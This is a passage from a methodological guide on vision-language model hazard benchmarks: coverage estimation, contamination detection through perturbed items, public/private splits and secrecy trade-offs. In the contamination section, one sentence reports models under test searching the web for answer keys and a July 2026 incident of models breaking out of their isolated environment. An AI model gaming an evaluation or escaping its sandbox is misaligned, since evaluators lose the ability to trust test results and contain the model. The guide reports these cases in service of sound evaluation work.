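The easiest improvement is to collect descriptions of incidents in people's own words. A form with fixed categories puts every new kind of hazard under "other", where it is easily lost. Short accounts like those in hospital injury reports work better, because the builder can sort them later and change the categories when an incident doesn't fit.

Model errors can also reveal conditions missing from the list. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) uses a statistical model of how known conditions affect a sensor. The researchers use significance tests to pick out the relevant scenes, experts look in them for conditions that might have triggered the failure, and the researchers add these to the model and test it again. A builder of a VLM test could do something similar by hand. If a model misses large,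 well-lit objects that it normally recognizes, someone should look for what those pictures have in common.

Outside contributors such as road workers, paediatric nurses and wheelchair users will each notice hazards that an engineer would miss. They should write down their hazards before seeing the builder's list, so that the list doesn't influence them and the overlap shows roughly how much it covers. If 28 of a nurse's 40 hazards are already on the list, it covers about 70% of what that nurse would report.

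The builder can also check the list against hazard types chosen by an outside group. Suppose the group draws 30 types from recent incidents and keeps them secret until the list is finished. If the list contains 24 of them, its estimated coverage of such types is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 91%. The group can then make scenes for all 30 types. If a model scores 85% on the builder's types and 60% on the six missing from the list, it probably does worse on unfamiliar hazards, though six types are too few to show by how much. The next round needs new types because the builder has now seen these.

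Finally, the builder should keep a running count of new hazard types. The 500 household reports might have added 58 new types in the first hundred, then 26, 15, 11 and 10 in the following hundreds. The Good–Turing estimate for the next hundred is about nine. If a hundred reports from another country add 20, the estimate doesn't apply there and the list needs expanding.

The builder should count severe accidents separately. Suppose only 40 of the 500 reports involve a life-threatening injury, and 16 types occur just once among those 40. The next report of such an injury then has an estimated 16/40, or 40%, chance of being a type not seen among the 40, compared with 9% for all accidents. The builder should therefore look for more reports of life-threatening injuries first.

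## Detecting and limiting contamination after publication

Adding newly found hazards keeps a test set up to date, but its older items lose value once developers have trained models on them. A model that has learned the answer to one picture of a pallet will get that picture right even if it would not recognize another pallet. Developers can train on a test set by accident, because training data collected from the web can include published test sets.

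### Three ways a test set can leak

The most obvious leak is of the test items themselves, including cropped, mirrored or reworded copies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a case in which training on reworded test questions raised a small language model's performance to GPT-4's level.

The second leak is through the source photographs. An edited picture of a deer on a road may be new even though the original photograph of the empty road has been public for years. ExceptionDrive, for example, adds its hazards to scenes from nuScenes, which many developers of driving models have probably used. A model that has memorized the original may still describe the road as empty after the edit. This leak would lower the score on hazardous scenes and raise it on safe ones, so its effect on the scores would look like prior-following.

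The third thing that can leak is the recipe for making test items. If a developer trains a model on thousands of pictures made with the same editor and paired with the same kinds of question, the model may learn that the unusual answer is correct when a picture looks odd. It would then do well on new items made from that recipe without getting better at recognizing hazards on a real road.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it. They say keeping the test private stops only one of their three kinds. In another, a model trained after an event may know how it ended, which could matter for a crash clip that was in the news. In the third, a model finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web for the published answer key. Cutting off web access usually prevents this, though they describe an incident in July 2026 in which models under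 test broke out of their isolated environment.

### Leaking a test on purpose

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, looked for a way to detect leaked items without access to a model's training data. They trained two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on the questions and answers of two benchmarks, MMStar and RealWorldQA. Both benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that can't be answered properly without the picture. The researchers then made an altered version of each item:

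1. They picked one of the wrong options at random as the new correct answer.
2. GPT-4o described a picture in which that answer would be right.
3. An image generator drew the picture, following the outlines of the original to keep its composition.
4. A person checked that the question had one clear answer.

In one example, a speed-limit sign changes from 35 to 45. Many of the generated pictures failed the last check. For RealWorldQA, 440 of 765 items remained. For MMStar, the paper reports 478 of 1,500 in its text but 495 in its tables.

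The table shows the results for MMStar. A pass means that the model trained once on the whole benchmark.

| Model | Training on the test | Original items | Altered items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | One pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
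| Qwen2-VL-7B | One pass | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

The clean models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, partly because the generator tended to draw the decisive detail larger and more clearly. The contaminated models' scores dropped on the altered items, to well below those of the clean models. Park and colleagues therefore flag a model if its score drops from the original items to the altered ones.

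The effect occurs with real photographs as well as generated images. The researchers trained LLaVA on one half of each pair in NaturalBench, which contains pairs of photographs with different correct answers. The clean model scored about 66% on both halves. The contaminated versions scored up to 98.6% on the half they had trained on, while their scores on the other half fell to between 53% and 62%.

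A less demanding check tests whether a model has become better at answering without the picture, but it missed some contamination. For example, one contaminated version of LLaVA scored 8.7% on MMStar without the pictures, while the clean model scored 19.4%.

### A weaker signal when the leak is diluted

In a more realistic trial than training on almost nothing but the test, Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into a training set of 665,000 examples and trained LLaVA on it for one pass. The contaminated model lost 1.8 points on the altered items, whereas the clean model had gained 4.3, so the method still detected the contamination.

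The 1.8 points amount to eight questions out of 440, which is well within chance. The model scored no higher on the original items than the clean model (51.8% compared with 52.1%), so the leak had not inflated the result that a leaderboard would show. The researchers used the same clean model as before, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

The signal was also uneven when LLaVA was trained on a mixture of six benchmarks, of which MMStar made up 13%. After one pass, the drop on MMStar ranged from 1.6 to 19.2 points depending on the training method. After three passes it was 32 to 36 points.

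A threshold of zero is also arbitrary. Clean LLaVA gained 31.5 points on MMStar, so a leak that reduced that gain by 25 points would go undetected. Clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points on RealWorldQA, or four questions, so a small chance variation would have been enough to flag it wrongly.

The method is cheap to run. GPT-4o's descriptions cost less than $1.50 per thousand, and each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds to generate on one graphics processor. OpenAI's o3 can do the checking for under $2 per thousand, but people had rejected 41 of the 294 RealWorldQA items it kept.

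### Why a drop on hazard items proves little

Park and colleagues' method requires altered items that are no harder than the originals, but hazard items are hard by design. If a builder adds a deer to a published photograph of an empty road, even an uncontaminated model may well do worse on the new picture. The models that Vo and colleagues tested did far worse on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones, and that gap is not evidence of contamination. A lower score on the altered picture may therefore come from contamination, from prior-following or from both.

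Removing the deer from a published picture doesn't solve the problem either. The edited picture should be easier, but a model that warns about everything would get the original right and the edited one wrong, so it would look contaminated.

*Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) keeps the picture and changes the task instead. The model answers the original question, describes the picture, proposes a question about it and judges whether a given answer is correct. When Liu and Zhang trained a model on the test questions, it got better at answering them but worse overall. In a hazard test, a model that answers "brake now" but describes an empty road is worth checking for contamination.

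Scores can also differ between tasks for reasons other than contamination. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 scored 77.4% on the questions and 99.1% on the descriptions, which another model graded. The gap is probably due to lenient grading or an easier task. Testing a model on other tasks can help find suspicious answers, but it can't measure how much a leak has raised a score.

### Comparing published pairs with unpublished ones

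A better method is to make more items than needed, publish a random half and keep the rest private. The two halves are equally hard and contain the same mix of hazards, apart from chance differences. A model that has never trained on the published items should do about equally well on both, however strong its priors are.

Suppose a builder makes 1,200 matched pairs, each from a different photograph, and publishes 600 of them. Before publication, a reference model gets 62% of the pairs right in each half. A year later, a new model gets 81% of the published pairs right and 70% of the unpublished ones. The gap, with its 95% interval, is

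0.81 − 0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19/600 + 0.70 × 0.30/600) ≈ 0.11 ± 0.048,

or about 6 to 16 points. The new model appears to have gained 19 points on the public test. About 11 of those probably come from having trained on the items, and the other 8 also appear on pairs it can't have trained on.

The new model's 8-point lead over the reference model could come from real progress or from a leak of the recipe. To find out which, the builder can test both models on pictures made in another way. Suppose the new model leads by only 1 point on 300 pairs of real photographs of the same hazards. If the two models disagree on a fifth of the pairs in both comparisons, the 7-point gap between the leads has an interval from about 1 to 13 points. This suggests that the new model has learned something specific to the edited pictures, but doesn't show how much.

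Detecting a smaller leak requires a larger test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap between the halves when accuracy is around 70%, the builder needs about 1,300 pairs in each half.

The public and private halves also have to be made at the same time. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test on which several model families scored up to 13% lower than on the original. Anyone who rebuilds a test later has to show that the new items aren't harder. This is difficult with pictures because the editor and the annotators may have changed.

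Recent comparisons of model scores on the public and private parts of test sets have had mixed results. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, found a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two parts across 47 model configurations, and no model did unusually well on the public part. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, and the difference (public minus private) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

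With 500 tasks in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 5 or 6 points. But all the models faced the same two halves, so their gaps should be similar if the public tasks were simply easier. Instead, the gaps cluster by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open models. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate and not as proof of contamination, which seems right given the small number of models from each developer.

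### When models train on the recipe

TSHA, the household hazard test by Yu and colleagues, has 1,707 test questions and its own training set of 64,961 questions. Training on that set raised a small Qwen model (3 billion parameters) from 64.2% to 82.5% on the test. It then scored higher than every model in the comparison that had not been trained on the set, including Claude 4 Sonnet at 80.0%.

Some of the gain is probably specific to the test. Accuracy on single-choice questions rose from 63% to 96%, and another small model reached 99.8%. On open-ended questions, the Qwen model improved by 10.4 points when GPT-4o, which had also drafted the annotations, did the scoring, but by only 2.4 when people did. Asking the trained models the single-choice questions without the pictures would show whether they had learned to recognize GPT-4o's wrong options from their wording.

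The two parts also share sources. Both contain frames from household videos, and 8% to 33% of neighbouring frames are near-duplicates, depending on how strict the comparison is. The paper describes panoramic images as reserved for testing, but its tables list 307 in the training set and 307 in the test set.

Yu and colleagues reply that the training also helps elsewhere. On five general benchmarks, the trained Qwen models gained an average of 1.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 1.2 at 7 billion and 0.4 at 72 billion. This counts against the idea that the models learned only the style of the test. But the benchmarks don't test hazards, so they can't show how much of the 18.3 points would carry over to a real kitchen. A hazard test made by another team would be more informative.

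In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained directly on counterfactual pairs. To make each pair, a vision-language model (VLM) planned an edit that would change the correct answer, an image editor made it, and a VLM checked the result. This produced 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing. Their method, Cross-World On-Policy Distillation, trains a small "student" model to imitate a "teacher" on both pictures and to match how the teacher's answer changes between them.

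The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, got both answers right on 65.8% of test pairs, up from 47.6%. Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, got 57.6%, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, got 50.0%. Unlike the student, these two models did not have the advantage of training on pictures from the same pipeline as the test.

There is good evidence that the student learned more than a trick. Its average on seven standard benchmarks, none of which came from the pipeline, rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. It also improved from 59.9% to 73.6% on questions about parts of the picture that the edit hadn't touched, where a model that gave an unusual answer to every edited picture should have done worse. Seeing the edited pictures was not enough to raise the score. Imitating the teacher on both the original and edited pictures, without the part of the training about how the answer changes, gave 59.1%,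 slightly less than the 60.6% from a similar method that used only the originals.

The gain on the pipeline's own test was still five times as large as the average gain elsewhere. Some of that is expected, since the training targeted this skill, but the way the pipeline makes its images may also have helped. For example, the editor always produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so unless the originals are also square, a model could tell the edited images from the originals by shape alone.

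Even a few examples in the prompt can have side effects. When Wang and colleagues gave their largest Qwen model 16 solved examples, its accuracy at counting legs rose by 29.4 points on counterfactual images but fell by 6.3 points on ordinary ones. A model that starts reporting extra legs on normal dogs may have become biased toward the unusual answer.

The best protection is to match each hazardous scene with a safe scene that has the same editing history. Remaking some pairs with a second editor also helps, since a model trained on the first editor's traces should lose its advantage on the remade pairs.

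### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | The items | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Evaluation by a third party | The items and honest reporting | It needs money and access to the model |
| Regeneration | New items | The recipe stays the same |
| Split by source image | The test part, from training on the same photographs | The photographs may be public elsewhere |
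| Marker string | Files that developers filter | Pictures circulate without it |
| Dated versions | Items newer than the model | Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable |
| Retirement | Readers, from outdated scores | Comparison with older results ends |

Testing a commercial model on a private set can expose the set, because the developer usually receives the pictures and could store them. Publishing the pictures without the answers, one of the levels of access listed in *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025), also gives little protection, because a few people could label a thousand road scenes in a day or two. Builders should use only part of the private set in each round of testing and get a written agreement that the developer won't keep or train on the pictures.

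Keeping test items secret also helps some tests more than others. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and found that withholding items narrowed the gap between published scores and what users got from the models, but the size of this effect varied widely between benchmarks.

Repeated testing leaks information even if nobody sees the items. *NitiBench+* mentions an audit of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard that found developers testing dozens of private variants and publishing the best. If a developer submits 20 variants, each with a true accuracy of 70%, to a test of 600 pairs, and their random errors are independent, the best will score about 73.5% on average. A third party can limit the number of attempts and publish all of them.

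*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that in a medical competition, small improvements on the public leaderboard, which used 103 images, often didn't hold on the private leaderboard. It also reports copies of test images in public training data. Comparing whole images had mostly missed these copies because the text around the scan had changed and some frames were mirrored. Before release, builders should search public datasets for their source photographs using crops and mirrored versions.

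Regeneration replaces memorised items, but each new picture needs the same checks as the originals. At Park and colleagues' yields, 600 new items would take about 1,040 to 1,820 attempts. Reusing the old photographs also leaves the second leak open.

Splitting by source image matters whenever a builder releases a training set or keeps part of the test private. In PriVE-Bench, Sun and colleagues made 455 edited fashion images from 76 originals, about six from each. A random split into halves would leave 97% of the originals with edits in both. Cui and colleagues avoided this in DreamRealm by keeping each original and its edits on the same side of the split.

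A marker string is a unique piece of random text in the dataset's files. Developers can filter out training documents that contain it, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files. This works for questions and answer keys, but the string is lost when someone reposts a picture on its own, and printing it on the picture would add an artifact.

Dated versions let readers identify items newer than a model's training data. To compare scores between versions, the builder can run a few open models with fixed weights on each. If they all score about 5 points higher on the new version, the new version is probably easier by about that much.

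### Secrecy and wrong labels

When a test is public, somebody eventually finds the mistakes its builders missed. If 3% of the answers in a private test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score 97%, while one that made the same mistakes as the key could score higher.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, gives every item a hash, a short code computed from the item's contents, and describes how a third party can audit the private portion of the test without seeing it. A builder who publishes the hashes of the unpublished pairs on release day can later prove that nobody has changed the pairs. A hash can't show whether the answer key is right, so someone still has to check the key against the pictures.

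Independent reviewers can sign a confidentiality agreement and label a random sample without seeing the answer key. If they find 9 errors in 300 items, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. The reviewers should not work for a company whose models take the test.

It is better to keep each item secret only for a limited time. *NitiBench+* has a public part, a private test and a reserve of 672 items that replaces the private test if it leaks. A builder of a hazard test could replace the private set every year, whether or not anything has leaked, by publishing the old set with its answer keys, moving the reserve into its place and making a new reserve. Outsiders could then check every label, though a year late. The builder should also save every model's answers, so that if someone finds a wrong key, the builder can correct the old scores without rerunning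 the models.
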